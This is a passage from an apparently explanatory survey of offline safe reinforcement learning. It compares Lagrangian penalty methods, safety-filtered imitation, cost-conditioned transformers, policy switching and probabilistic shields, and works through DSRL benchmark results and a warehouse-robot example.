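In the first row the robot exceeds its budget by 30%, yet the estimated collision rate is exactly 2%, so nothing in training reveals the problem. More rounds wouldn't help, because every round uses the same estimate. In the last row, two extra collisions make the robot stop unnecessarily at a third of crossings.

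Online training can correct such errors. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) examines three reference implementations of online Lagrangian methods. All three use a learned cost critic to improve the policy but update the multiplier from measured cost. If the critic underestimates cost, the policy may behave badly for a while, but the multiplier keeps rising as long as collisions continue. Offline, both updates rely on estimates from the same log, so one error can distort both.

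The absolute size of the estimate also matters more than in ordinary offline reinforcement learning. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that small biases in value estimates rarely hurt performance when reward is the only goal. The policy mostly needs to rank actions correctly. Adding one percentage point to every estimated collision rate in the warehouse would not change the ranking at any given multiplier. But it would raise the estimate for slow crossings to 2%, which is the entire budget, so the algorithm would stop choosing fast crossings.

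A learner that penalises estimated cost tends to choose options whose cost it underestimates. Suppose a robot can choose among five equally rewarding routes, and each route has a true collision rate of 2% and 100 trips in the log. There is a 51% chance that at least one route shows no collisions. The learner will pick such a route and underestimate its cost. Raising the multiplier strengthens this preference for routes that merely look safe. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated cost as a main cause of constraint violations during online training, where, unlike in offline training, new data can expose the error.

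### Three ways to deal with unreliable cost estimates

The most direct approach adds a Lagrangian penalty to an existing offline method and accepts the critic's estimates. BEAR-Lag does this with BEAR, an offline algorithm that keeps the policy close to the logged actions. CPQ, COptiDICE and O3SRL each change how the algorithm handles cost.

**CPQ** (constraints penalized Q-learning) treats actions outside the data as risky. According to Chemingui and colleagues, it also updates its reward estimates using only transitions it considers safe. In the warehouse, CPQ would assign a high safety cost to reversing, which no operator ever tried, so the policy wouldn't favor reversing even if the critic overestimated its reward. But if few logged actions appear safe, the policy may do almost nothing.

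Like Ko and colleagues' algorithm, **COptiDICE** weights each logged step by how much more or less often the new policy would visit it. It updates λ from the weighted average of recorded costs, so it doesn't need a separate run of fitted Q evaluation.

The method depends on correct weights. In *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) proved that a shortcut that makes related algorithms more stable and improves their reward also changes what the weights mean. The weights still correct for how often the new policy chooses an action in a given state, but no longer for how often it reaches that state. If 10% of logged steps were at dangerous crossings but the new policy would spend 30% of its steps there, the faulty weights would count those crossings at a third of their proper frequency. Adding the shortcut directly to COptiDICE made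 it fail completely to keep within the cost limit, so the researchers added a step that recovers the missing state frequencies.

**O3SRL**, from Chemingui and colleagues, removes the separate evaluation step. It restricts the multiplier to a few fixed values, five between 0 and 5 in the main experiments, and chooses among them with EXP3, a *bandit* algorithm. Bandit algorithms make repeated choices, observing only the result of the option they pick each time. EXP3 keeps a probability for each option and adjusts it after each result.

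In each round, O3SRL draws a multiplier, trains the policy briefly on the penalised reward, and uses the resulting value estimate to update the probabilities. The penalised reward is

$$r'=r-\lambda\big(c-(1-\gamma)d\big)$$

so each step has a small allowance out of the total budget d. The bandit favours multipliers that give a low penalised value, since it plays the multiplier's side of the game. If the policy overspends, a high multiplier lowers the value and becomes more likely. If the policy stays under budget, the unused allowance counts as a bonus that grows with λ, so low multipliers become more likely.

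This avoids repeated evaluation runs, whose errors could build up over the rounds, but it still requires estimating cost. The proof assumes that the offline learner's value estimate is correct on average, which is hard to ensure when the log has gaps. The proof also applies to the average of all the policies, whereas the working version keeps only the last one to save memory. In the warehouse cycle, this could leave the robot with the policy that always crosses fast. A neural network that trains for only ten steps between bandit updates probably never adapts fully to one multiplier, which may act as a rough form of averaging.

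### Results on a common benchmark

Researchers usually compare these methods on DSRL, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built. It has 38 simulated tasks in three groups:

- 21 tasks from SafetyGymnasium, in which robots move to goals, press buttons or run under a speed limit
- 8 tasks from BulletSafetyGym, in which balls, cars, drones and four-legged "ants" run or circle within boundaries
- 9 driving tasks from MetaDrive

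To create the logs, Liu and colleagues trained safe reinforcement learning agents online under a range of cost limits and pooled the resulting trajectories. To keep the data varied, they removed trajectories with nearly the same reward and cost as many others. This left more than 75,000 trajectories, ranging from cautious to reckless. They also supply filters that thin out the data, delete chosen ranges of reward and cost, or relabel some dangerous trajectories as safe. In their tests, most methods incurred less cost with more data.

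DSRL normalizes reward using the lowest and highest totals observed for the task. It divides cost by the budget, so a cost score above 1 means the policy failed. The test limits only the average cost per episode.

In Liu and colleagues' first comparison, which averaged results over three budgets, the penalty methods were too risky on some tasks and too cautious on others. CPQ incurred 12.5 times the permitted cost on one button-pressing task. On the driving tasks, it was safe mainly because it hardly drove; it used about 5% of its budget and scored slightly below zero on reward.

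Chemingui and colleagues used a stricter budget of 5 on the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks. They trained each method three times per task and ran each resulting policy for 20 episodes. Averaged over the eight tasks, the results were:

| Method | Tasks within budget | Average reward | Average cost relative to budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAR-Lag | 1 of 8 | 0.46 | 14.5 |
| COptiDICE | 1 of 8 | 0.55 | 8.8 |
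| CPQ | 5 of 8 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| O3SRL | 8 of 8 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

BEAR-Lag stayed within budget on only one task, a running task where it earned a reward of 0.02. CPQ stayed within budget on five tasks, but its reward was close to zero or negative on three of them. O3SRL was the only one of the nine methods compared to meet the budget on every task, and it earned a reasonable reward. The other methods included some that clone only safe trajectories and some that adapt the policy to a chosen budget.

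On the task where a drone runs between boundaries, O3SRL's average cost was within budget, but one of its three training runs went to about twice the budget. The average was 0.68 of the budget, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs can't be negative, those figures are possible only if the other two runs had almost no cost. An operator who trained a single policy could have ended up with the unsafe one and would have had no simulator to reveal it. O3SRL also went over budget on one of seven further tasks from SafetyGymnasium, with 1.31 times the permitted cost.

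The results depend heavily on the range of multipliers. When Chemingui and colleagues lowered the highest available value from 5 to 2, O3SRL exceeded the budget on five of the eight tasks, in one case by a factor of 13. Raising it to 10 kept all eight within budget but reduced average reward from 0.51 to 0.46. A higher maximum is therefore safer when the policy can't be tested. The right range also depends on the units of reward and cost, so 5 isn't a safe default for other problems.

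A test with fixed multipliers on the drone-circling task helps show what the bandit contributes. At a budget of 5, the second-highest multiplier gave a reward of 0.47 at zero cost, almost matching O3SRL's 0.49. The middle multiplier incurred 2.5 times the permitted cost. A good fixed penalty can work, but Chemingui and colleagues could identify it only by running the finished policies in the simulator. The bandit adapted to the budget using the log. Its advantage grew with looser limits, and at a budget of 40 it earned 0.65, compared with 0.52 for the best fixed multiplier that stayed within budget.

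### What the 2026 results add

Newer comparisons confirm that the older penalty methods are unreliable. Keswani and colleagues report results for the same eight tasks at the same budget. COptiDICE again met the budget on one task. CPQ met it on two, both with zero reward. BCQ-Lag, which adds a Lagrangian penalty to a different offline algorithm, exceeded it on all eight. CPQ's results differed sharply between the two studies. On the car-circling task, it had no cost in Chemingui and colleagues' comparison and 4.5 times the permitted cost in Keswani and colleagues'.

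CPQ and COptiDICE still exceed their budgets on most tasks when the budgets are looser. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, retrained both methods on 15 other DSRL tasks with budgets of 20 and 25. CPQ stayed within budget on four tasks but earned very little reward on three of them, and COptiDICE stayed within budget on two.

Neither study tested O3SRL, so the original experiments are still the only evidence for its result on all eight tasks. But other methods have since matched that result without a multiplier. Keswani and colleagues' method, for example, met the budget on all eight tasks. It trains the policy to increase reward in states it classes as feasible and to reduce violations elsewhere, so it never has to balance reward against cost in the same state.

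Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, keep the budget on total cost but separate the two goals differently. Their method, BCRL, first ignores reward and learns the lowest future cost achievable after each action. It then allows only actions whose lowest future cost fits within the remaining budget, and maximises reward among them. As the episode proceeds, the method updates the budget to account for costs and chance events. Because the cost estimate no longer depends on the policy being trained for reward, the two can't destabilise each other as they can in the Lagrangian game.

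In the warehouse, BCRL would rule out crossing fast, because a 5% risk exceeds the 2% budget. The robot would always cross slowly and earn 7 instead of 7.75. Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that their rule can be stricter than the original constraint when outcomes are random. The stricter rule gives some protection against estimation errors. If the log showed no collisions among slow crossings, the robot would still cross slowly and stay within budget, whereas the Lagrangian mixture would exceed it. But if the log showed three collisions among slow crossings, BCRL would rule those out too, and the robot would always wait.

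BCRL's cost, averaged over three budgets, was within the limit on all eight BulletSafetyGym tasks. Across the tasks, its average reward was 0.58 and its average cost was 0.67 of the budget. Brahmanage and Kumar also trained it on historical ship movements in the Singapore Strait. Ships following its policy completed 88% of their journeys, compared with 73% for the next-best method. Their rate of close encounters was 0.26, compared with 0.30 for the recorded ships and 0.23 for the next-best method.

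## Selecting and labelling demonstrations by their safety

Lagrangian methods have to estimate a new policy's safety cost. Imitation learning can avoid this by keeping the ordinary cloning loss and changing the data. The log already records each trajectory's cost, so an engineer can delete the high-cost trajectories, or label each one with its cost and use the labels to specify which ones the policy should imitate.

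### Cloning only the safe trajectories

The simplest version, BC-Safe, deletes every trajectory whose total cost exceeds the budget and clones the rest. It needs one yes-or-no label per trajectory and no critic or multiplier.

If the clone copies the remaining behaviour perfectly, and the same behaviour always has the same result, its expected cost is the average cost of its training trajectories. None of them exceeds the budget, so the average is usually well below it. For example, if the budget is 20 and the remaining costs are spread evenly from 0 to 20, the clone averages 10, which leaves room for imitation errors.

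Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much room below the cost budget matters by cloning different parts of the same logs on five tasks. BC-Safe, which clones only trajectories within the budget, met the budget on all five tasks, and its cost averaged 39% of the budget. Policies cloned from trajectories with costs close to the budget exceeded it on two tasks, reaching 3.6 times the budget on one of them.

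The filter works better on whole trajectories than on short segments. Haroon and Fleming found that ordinary BC-Safe, which selects whole trajectories, met the budget on 12 of 15 tasks, while a version that selects segments met it on only 2. They argue that avoiding a hazard takes many coordinated steps, which selecting segments breaks up.

In the first DSRL comparison, Liu and colleagues reported results for 23 tasks, averaged over three cost budgets. BC-Safe's cost was within the limit on 19 tasks, while the next best method, the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), managed 13. But BC-Safe was also conservative, with an average reward of 0.27 on the SafetyGymnasium tasks, compared with 0.48 for CDT.

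### Giving the policy a cost target

BC-Safe learns nothing from the trajectories it deletes, and each new budget requires filtering the data and training again. CDT keeps all the trajectories and labels them instead. It extends the Decision Transformer, which uses the architecture behind language models to predict the next action in a sequence.

For each logged step, CDT calculates the reward and cost remaining in the trajectory. The model learns to predict the recorded action from these two numbers and the most recent states and actions. To run the model, the operator sets a target for each number, such as a reward of 80 and a cost of 10. After every step, the system subtracts the reward and cost just received from these targets. The operator can therefore use the same model with different cost limits, but the system must be able to measure cost while it runs.

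The reward and cost targets can conflict. If the best logged trajectory with a cost of at most 10 earned a reward of 60, no example shows how to earn 80 at that cost, and the model might exceed the cost limit to reach the reward. CDT adds copies of the best safe trajectory, labelled as if it had met both targets, so that the model learns to fall short on reward rather than exceed the limit. CDT exceeded the limit on all five of Liu and colleagues' tasks without these copies and met it on all five with them, earning an average reward of 0.83, compared with 0.71 for BC-Safe.

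CDT was less reliable on harder tasks. Haroon and Fleming found that it exceeded the cost limit on eight navigation tasks even when they set its cost target to a fifth of that limit.

Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, blame CDT for treating the cost budget as a target to hit, like reward, rather than a limit to stay under. If the operator enters a cost target of 20, CDT imitates trajectories that cost about 20. The log may contain few of these, and small errors in copying them can push the cost over the limit.

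Their method, B2R, deletes the trajectories that exceed the budget and then shifts the cost labels of the others:

$$\hat C'_t=\hat C_t+\big(d-C(\tau)\big)$$

Here Ĉ_t is the cost still to come at step t, C(τ) is the trajectory's total cost and d is the budget. With a budget of 20, the labels of a trajectory that cost 8 run from 20 down to 12 instead of from 8 down to 0. Every safe trajectory, including the very cautious ones, becomes an example of what to do with a budget of 20. The reward labels don't change, so the operator can still ask for a high reward.

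In Su and colleagues' tests, B2R met the limit on 35 of DSRL's 38 tasks, with results again averaged over three budgets. On the SafetyGymnasium tasks, its reward was 0.42, compared with 0.34 for BC-Safe, and the two methods had almost the same safety cost.

B2R's theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It assumes that the model implicitly predicts its own costs accurately and that its planned behaviour leaves a margin below the budget. Even then, the bound is weak when the budget is small. For a 200-step episode with a cost of at most 1 per step and a budget of 5, the guaranteed probability of staying within budget is at most 6%.

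### Switching between policies

Another way to serve several budgets is to train a few policies and choose between them at run time. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024) do this with CAPS, described in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. CAPS usually has two policies, one trained only to maximise reward and the other only to minimise cost. At each step, both propose an action. CAPS permits an action if the cost so far plus the action's estimated future cost fits within the budget, and takes the permitted action with the highest estimated reward. If neither action fits, it takes the one with the lower estimated cost.

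This again requires a cost estimate, but an easier one than a Lagrangian method needs. CAPS estimates the cost of taking an action and then following the cost-minimising policy, so it doesn't have to evaluate a series of new policies. When Chemingui and colleagues instead estimated each policy's cost separately with fitted Q evaluation, the estimates often put both proposals over budget, and the system earned much less reward.

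In the warehouse, the reward policy would propose crossing fast and the cost policy would propose waiting. Crossing fast is over budget, so the robot would always wait, even though crossing slowly is within budget. CAPS can include more policies trained on a mixture of reward and cost, and one of these might propose crossing slowly. In the benchmark tests, four policies did better than two, but eight did little better than four.

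CAPS's guarantee is also weaker when outcomes are random. Even with perfect cost estimates, the bound on expected cost exceeds the budget by up to Tε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the most that chance can change the lowest achievable future cost in one step. If ε is 0.1 and the episode has 200 steps, the bound allows an expected cost of 25 on a budget of 5.

CCAC (constraint-conditioned actor-critic) trains a single policy and critics that all take the budget as an input, so the policy can adapt to budgets absent from training. *CORMA* (2026) extends CCAC to several cost limits at once by giving it a list of thresholds, and still uses BC-Safe as a conservative reference.

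### Why tight budgets are harder

These methods did worse when Chemingui and colleagues tested them at a budget of 5 in the O3SRL comparison:

| Method | Tasks within budget | Average reward | Highest cost relative to budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 1 of 8 | 0.46 | 4.7 |
| CDT | 2 of 8 | 0.61 | 6.6 |
| CCAC | 4 of 8 | 0.59 | 24.6 |
| CAPS | 6 of 8 | 0.43 | 5.7 |

The earlier CAPS experiments show the same decline across the 38 tasks. With a budget of 80 on SafetyGymnasium and 40 elsewhere, CAPS met the limit on 33 tasks and CDT on 25. When these budgets were lowered to 10 and 5, the totals fell to 18 for CAPS and 11 for CDT.

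One reason is that a tight filter leaves few trajectories to train on, so the clone makes more mistakes. Few remain because the logs are designed to cover a wide range of costs. In the original CDT experiments, the cost limits for the agents that produced the data started at 5 or 10 and rose to 80. If total costs were spread evenly from 0 to 80, a budget of 40 would keep half the trajectories, while a budget of 5 would keep one in sixteen.

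BC-Safe also has less room for extra violations. Trajectories with costs spread evenly from 0 to 5 average 2.5, so a policy that matches this average can incur only 2.5 more violations in an episode of several hundred steps before it exceeds the budget of 5. Five of BC-Safe's seven failures were small, with costs between 1.15 and 1.62 times the budget, or about three extra violations at most.

CAPS stayed within the cost budget more often, but it used no more than 11% of the budget on any of the six tasks where it succeeded. When CCAC failed, it exceeded the budget by far more. On the task where a ball runs in a circle, its average cost was ten times the budget. The reported spread implies that one of its three training runs reached about 31 times the budget while the other two had almost no cost.

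A designer can try to reshape the log instead of discarding most of it. *OASIS* (2024) calls a dataset "tempting" if staying close to it leads to unsafe behaviour, and uses a diffusion model to shift the data's distribution before offline training.

### When a safe outcome was luck

More data would help with a tight budget, but filtering could still keep careless demonstrations that incurred little cost by luck. In BulletSafetyGym, agents incur cost for leaving a permitted region or, in some tasks, for moving too fast. These costs follow directly from how the agent moves, so a low total is good evidence of careful behaviour. A low total is weaker evidence in the warehouse, where collisions depend partly on whether something else is crossing at the same moment.

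If the engineer deletes all 21 collisions from the warehouse log, 380 fast crossings, 99 slow crossings and 5 waits remain. A clone of this filtered log crosses fast 78.5% of the time, compared with 79.2% before. Its expected collision rate is

$$0.785\times 5\%+0.205\times 1\%\approx 4.13\%$$

The clone trained on unfiltered data collided in 4.16% of crossings. Filtering multiplies the frequency of each action by its chance of a safe outcome, which is 95% for fast crossings and 99% for slow ones, so the proportions of fast and slow crossings hardly change. The clone trained on the filtered data therefore still collides at twice the permitted rate, even though every remaining example is safe. A log of a million crossings would give the same result.

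The same thing happens in longer episodes. A driver who always drives the same way and has an independent 5% chance of a violation at each of 200 steps averages 10 violations per episode, but about 6% of episodes have five or fewer. BC-Safe with a budget of 5 would keep only those episodes, and the clone would still drive like the original driver and average 10 violations.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes this failure for policies that take a target reward as input. In its gambling example, one action always earns 1, while another earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall. The log contains equal numbers of both. A policy given a target of 1 imitates the runs that earned exactly 1, a third of which were lucky gambles. It therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it is trained on.

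They prove that such a policy can reliably reach its target only if selecting runs by outcome doesn't distort how the environment appears to respond to actions. The filtered warehouse log violates this condition because it contains hundreds of fast crossings and no collisions. CDT and B2R have the same weakness, since both label trajectories by outcome. In their benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues also observe that CDT struggles on complex, highly random tasks.

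CDT guards against lucky trajectories by deleting those with unusual combinations of reward and cost. On a drone task, this filter kept it within budget when up to 1.5% of the high-cost trajectories were falsely labelled low-cost, but not at 2%. However, the filter works only when lucky trajectories are rare. In the warehouse, 95% of fast crossings end safely, so they are the most common trajectories in the log and the filter would keep them.

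### Filtering by estimated risk

The remedy is to judge a trajectory by the average result of behaving that way. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, sorts trajectories into groups that are independent of chance events, then labels each trajectory with its group's average reward. On the gambling task, both ESPER and a standard offline method that estimates expected reward learned to take the certain payment every time.

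In the warehouse, a filter based on collisions would group the data by the three actions. Fast crossings have an observed collision rate of 5%, so the filter would remove all 400, including the 380 that ended safely. It would keep all 100 slow crossings, including the one that ended in a collision.

A softer option is to weight actions instead of deleting them. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the cloning loss for each logged action by

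$$\exp\big(\beta\,(V_c(s)-Q_c(s,a))\big)$$

where Q_c is the estimated future cost of the action, V_c is the estimated future cost from that state, and β controls how strongly the weights favour safer actions. The table compares the options in the warehouse, with the log's collision rates as the estimates:

| Training data | Fast | Slow | Wait | Expected collision rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
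| Full log | 79.2% | 19.8% | 1.0% | 4.16% | 9.3 |
| Collisions removed | 78.5% | 20.5% | 1.0% | 4.13% | 9.3 |
| Actions above 2% estimated risk removed | 0% | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0.95% | 6.8 |
| Weighted by estimated cost, β = 60 | 25% | 69% | 6% | 1.9% | 7.4 |

The weighted clone's reward is close to 7.75, the best available within the budget, but only because β suits these particular collision rates. At β = 30, the clone would collide in 3.1% of crossings. Like BCRL, both remedies also depend on how well the log measures risk.

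Weighting individual actions can also fail in longer tasks, even with exact costs from the benchmark. When Haroon and Fleming tested it on two running-robot tasks with a cost limit of 20, the resulting policies incurred costs as high as 235 and 169. Koirala and colleagues report that their full method stays within its limits. Besides weighting actions, it uses a generative model to propose them, and restricts that model to its most typical outputs.

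Haroon and Fleming's own method scores whole trajectories by estimated safety, which keeps manoeuvres intact. A person compares pairs of short clips and picks the safer one, though in their experiments the benchmark's cost function supplied these choices. A network trained on the comparisons scores each state, and a trajectory's score is the average over its states. Scores fall as a violation approaches, so a near miss can lower a trajectory's score even without a violation. The network's input does not include actions, so it could tell fast crossings from slow ones only if the recorded state included speed.

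The method then uses 200 yes-or-no labels to decide how many of the best-scoring trajectories to clone. It met the budget on 12 of 15 tasks, matching BC-Safe without a label for every trajectory. On four tasks it also certified the selected data, using a test with at most a 10% chance of approving a selection in which more than a quarter of the trajectories exceed the budget. Haroon and Fleming stress that the certificate covers the training data, not the policy. The warehouse log contains no unsafe trajectories once its collisions are removed, but the policy cloned from it still collides in 4.13% of crossings.

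## Computing a shield from logged data

A policy cloned from filtered data can still choose a dangerous action, which a shield could block at run time. Computing the shield is straightforward if engineers already have a model of where each action leads, but much harder if they have to estimate that model from the log.

### Working backwards from a known model

Suppose a robot is driving towards a shelf. Its state is the number of free cells ahead and its speed in cells per step. At each step it slows down by one, keeps its speed or speeds up by one, to a maximum of three, and then moves forward at the new speed. It collides if the new speed is greater than the number of free cells.

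The computation starts from the collisions and works backwards:

1. Mark every state in which all actions cause an immediate collision. These are speed 2 with no free cells, and speed 3 with zero or one free cell.
2. Mark every state in which all actions lead to a collision or to a marked state. This adds speed 3 with two free cells, because braking to speed 2 uses up both.
3. Repeat until a pass adds nothing. Here the third pass adds nothing.

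The shield then blocks every action that leads to a marked state. For example, when the robot is at speed 2 with five free cells, the shield prevents it from speeding up, even though the collision would come two steps later.

If an action can have several outcomes, the search uses the worst one, so it marks a state when every action available to the robot could lead to a marked state. Könighofer and colleagues note that the running time grows in proportion to the size of the model's graph, and that current methods can handle billions of states.

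This worst-case rule can block nearly everything, because most actions have some tiny chance of ending badly. A probabilistic shield instead calculates the lowest achievable probability of a violation from each state:

$$\beta(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe}\\ \min_a \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\beta(s') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The shield permits an action if the average of β, the risk of reaching an unsafe state, over the action's possible next states stays below a threshold. The usual way to solve the equation for β is to start at zero in every safe state and repeat the calculation until the values settle. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these values approach the answer from below, so stopping early understates the risk. Their shield uses an upper bound on β instead.

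Designers often count only violations within a fixed number of steps, because even rare events become almost certain over unlimited time. If that number is too small, the shield can miss later dangers. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent chose between two roads and then followed its choice for 100 steps. The agent took the more rewarding road when its shield covered 75 steps or fewer, and 40.1% of episodes became unsafe. When the shield covered at least 100 steps, the agent took the other road and had no unsafe episodes.

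### Attaching the shield to a finished policy

The simplest way to combine a shield with a policy is *masking*. Let m(s,a) be 1 if the shield permits action a in state s and 0 if it doesn't. The shielded policy is

$$\pi_{\text{shielded}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,m(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,m(s,a')}$$

The denominator rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, note that this works on a fully trained policy as well as during training. If the shield permits no action, their version switches to a default policy.

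Suppose a clone crosses fast with probability 0.98, crosses slowly with probability 0.019 and waits with probability 0.001. If the shield blocks fast crossings, the robot crosses slowly 95% of the time and waits 5% of the time. Those proportions depend on the probabilities of the two unlikely actions, which training shaped least. If the clone had given waiting a probability of 0.01 instead, it would have behaved almost the same without the shield, but with the shield it would wait about a third of the time.

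Masking fails if the policy assigns zero probability to every permitted action, as a deterministic cloned policy may. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) handles this case by choosing uniformly among the safest actions. A designer can also replace a blocked action with a fixed one such as braking, with the policy's second choice, or with the most similar permitted action.

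All these corrections come after training. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) found that shields gave better results when they were in place during learning than when they were added only afterwards. An offline learner can get part of this benefit by applying the shield's restrictions while it computes its policy.

### Building the model from counts

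When only a log is available, the obvious model uses observed frequencies as probabilities. A shield built on the warehouse frequencies would treat waiting as perfectly safe based on five cases. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) shows experimentally that shields based on such point estimates can violate the safety limit.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimated probability with an interval. If the log contains N(s,a) examples of action a in state s, the interval extends on either side of the estimate by

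$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N(s,a)}}$$

This margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed average is likely to be from the true one. The method calculates δ_T, the permitted chance that one interval misses the true value, by dividing a total error δ (0.1 in the experiments) by the number of possible transitions in the model. The chance that at least one interval misses its true value is then at most 10%.

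The shield assumes the least favourable probabilities within those intervals. Let V(s) be the worst-case probability of reaching a goal without a violation if the policy acts as safely as it can. V is 1 in goal states and 0 in unsafe states. Elsewhere,

$$Q(s,a)=\min_{P\in\text{intervals}}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)$$

With a risk threshold θ, the shield permits action a if Q(s,a), the calculated chance of staying safe, is above 1 − θ. If all the true probabilities lie inside their intervals, the real chance of staying safe after a permitted action is at least Q(s,a).

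The method makes three main assumptions:

- The engineer knows which states are unsafe.
- The engineer knows the transition graph, meaning every state that each action can lead to, though not how likely each one is.
- Every state has at least one action that meets the threshold.

The transition graph supplies information that the log can't, as the two-warehouse example showed. Suppose no operator ever reversed the robot. If the graph includes falling off the loading ramp as a possible outcome of reversing, the interval for the probability of a fall runs from nearly 0 to 1, and the shield blocks reversing. If the graph includes only the aisle behind the robot, the shield treats reversing as certain to be safe.

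The third assumption often fails when data is scarce. In that case the method picks the action closest to the threshold and permits any others within a tolerance of it. The guarantee doesn't cover states where this fallback applies.

Counting also requires states to recur. Shperberg and colleagues observe that when positions and speeds are continuous, the chance of visiting exactly the same state twice is effectively zero. Brorholt and colleagues' 2023 shield divides the continuous state space into cells and simulates each action from several points in every cell. A log, however, contains only the points that the operators happened to reach.

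### The warehouse intervals

The warehouse log contains three actions with two outcomes each, so the model has six transitions. With a total error of 0.1, δ_T is 0.1/6 and the margin is about 1.55/√N. The table compares the resulting upper limits on the collision rate with exact binomial limits at the same error level. Both sets of limits are based on the observed collision rate, whereas Galesloot and colleagues used a smoothed estimate in their experiments.

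| Action | Collisions in the log | Upper limit, Hoeffding | Upper limit, exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross fast | 20 of 400 | 12.7% | 8.2% |
| Cross slowly | 1 of 100 | 16.5% | 6.7% |
| Wait | 0 of 5 | 69% | 62% |

At a threshold of 15%, the Hoeffding shield permits only fast crossings, the action with the highest observed collision rate. It does not permit slow crossings while blocking fast ones at any threshold. At 10%, it permits no action, and the fallback rule again selects fast crossings.

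Fixing this would take a lot more data. If 1% of slow crossings continued to end in a collision, the log would need about 1,500 slow crossings to certify a 5% limit and about 24,000 to certify the operator's 2% limit.

Most of that requirement comes from the choice of inequality. Hoeffding's margin is the same for an outcome that happens half the time as for one that happens 1% of the time, although the observed frequency of the rarer one varies much less. Exact binomial limits account for this and rank the two crossings correctly, so a 7% threshold would permit slow crossings and block fast ones. About 200 slow crossings with two collisions would certify slow crossings at a 5% threshold, and about 1,100 with 11 collisions would certify them at 2%. Galesloot and colleagues chose Hoeffding's inequality for simplicity and note that tighter intervals are possible.

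Better statistics barely help with waiting, because five observations are too few. Thirty waits without a collision would bring the exact limit below 15%.

Interval shields therefore favour the actions that operators took most often. Brorholt and colleagues observed a similar effect in 2026 with a shield updated as the agent collected data. In a simulated aircraft task, the agent often visited certain profitable states, which had narrower intervals and so looked safer than less explored states. The shield was mostly using its fallback rule, and the final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above its 5% threshold.

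### Improving a policy inside the shield

Galesloot and colleagues use their shield within *safe policy improvement*, a family of offline methods that start from a baseline policy and try to earn more reward with little risk of earning less. "Safe" here refers to reward, so if the baseline causes collisions, the new policy may too.

SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping) changes an action's probability only if the log contains enough examples of that action, and otherwise keeps the baseline policy's probability. The shielded version first removes the blocked actions from the baseline policy and divides their probability equally among the permitted ones. It then optimizes for reward using only the permitted actions.

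Equal division can change a policy much more than masking does. Suppose a shield built from the floor plan blocks fast crossings in the warehouse and permits the other two actions. Masking the log's proportions gives 95% slow crossings and 5% waits, while equal division gives 59% and 41%. SPIBB would then replace the waits with slow crossings, which earn more, but only if five examples meet its minimum. Galesloot and colleagues require more than three examples in three of their four benchmarks, which would allow the change, and more than seven in the fourth, which would leave the robot waiting at 41% of crossings.

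The four benchmarks differ greatly in size:

| Benchmark | Task | States | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | Reach a goal while avoiding five traps | 50 | 20% |
| Wet Chicken | Paddle close to a waterfall without going over | 26 | 20% |
| Frozen Lake | Cross slippery ice without falling into a hole | 64 | 20% |
| Pacman | Cross a maze while avoiding two ghosts | about 118,000 | 1% |

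Galesloot and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and reported the average performance of all runs and of the worst ten. They tested shielded versions of SPIBB and of DUIPI, a method that penalises actions whose value is uncertain. The shielded versions generally did better on both measures when logs were small, and performed similarly to the unshielded versions when logs were large. The biggest difference was in Pacman, where the worst ten shielded runs did better on average than the full set of unshielded runs at every log size.

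These results show that the shield helps when data is scarce, but they don't test its risk threshold directly. The researchers judged safety from reward, because unsafe states carry a negative reward in all four tasks. A negative average reward proves that the policy sometimes reaches an unsafe state, but a policy with a positive average may still exceed the threshold, since successes can outweigh occasional visits to unsafe states. On Frozen Lake with little data, the shielded policies avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

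The Pacman threshold also looks too strict for the guarantee to have applied with small logs. Even in the tiny warehouse model, certifying a 1% risk with Hoeffding intervals would take about 24,000 collision-free examples of an action. In Pacman, the permitted error is divided among far more transitions, which makes each interval wider. The shield probably relied on its fallback rule much of the time, so its success in Pacman suggests that ranking actions by worst-case risk is useful even when none meets the threshold.

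The logs were also unusually varied, as in other benchmarks. The policies that produced them acted at random half the time in three benchmarks and 95% of the time in Wet Chicken. A log of routine operation would have more gaps, which the shield would have to block.

### How permitted risks add up

Even when all the assumptions hold, the threshold limits the risk of each decision on its own. An action passes if the policy could keep the risk low by acting as safely as possible afterwards. Nothing requires the policy to act that safely, and the shield doesn't account for risks the policy has already taken.

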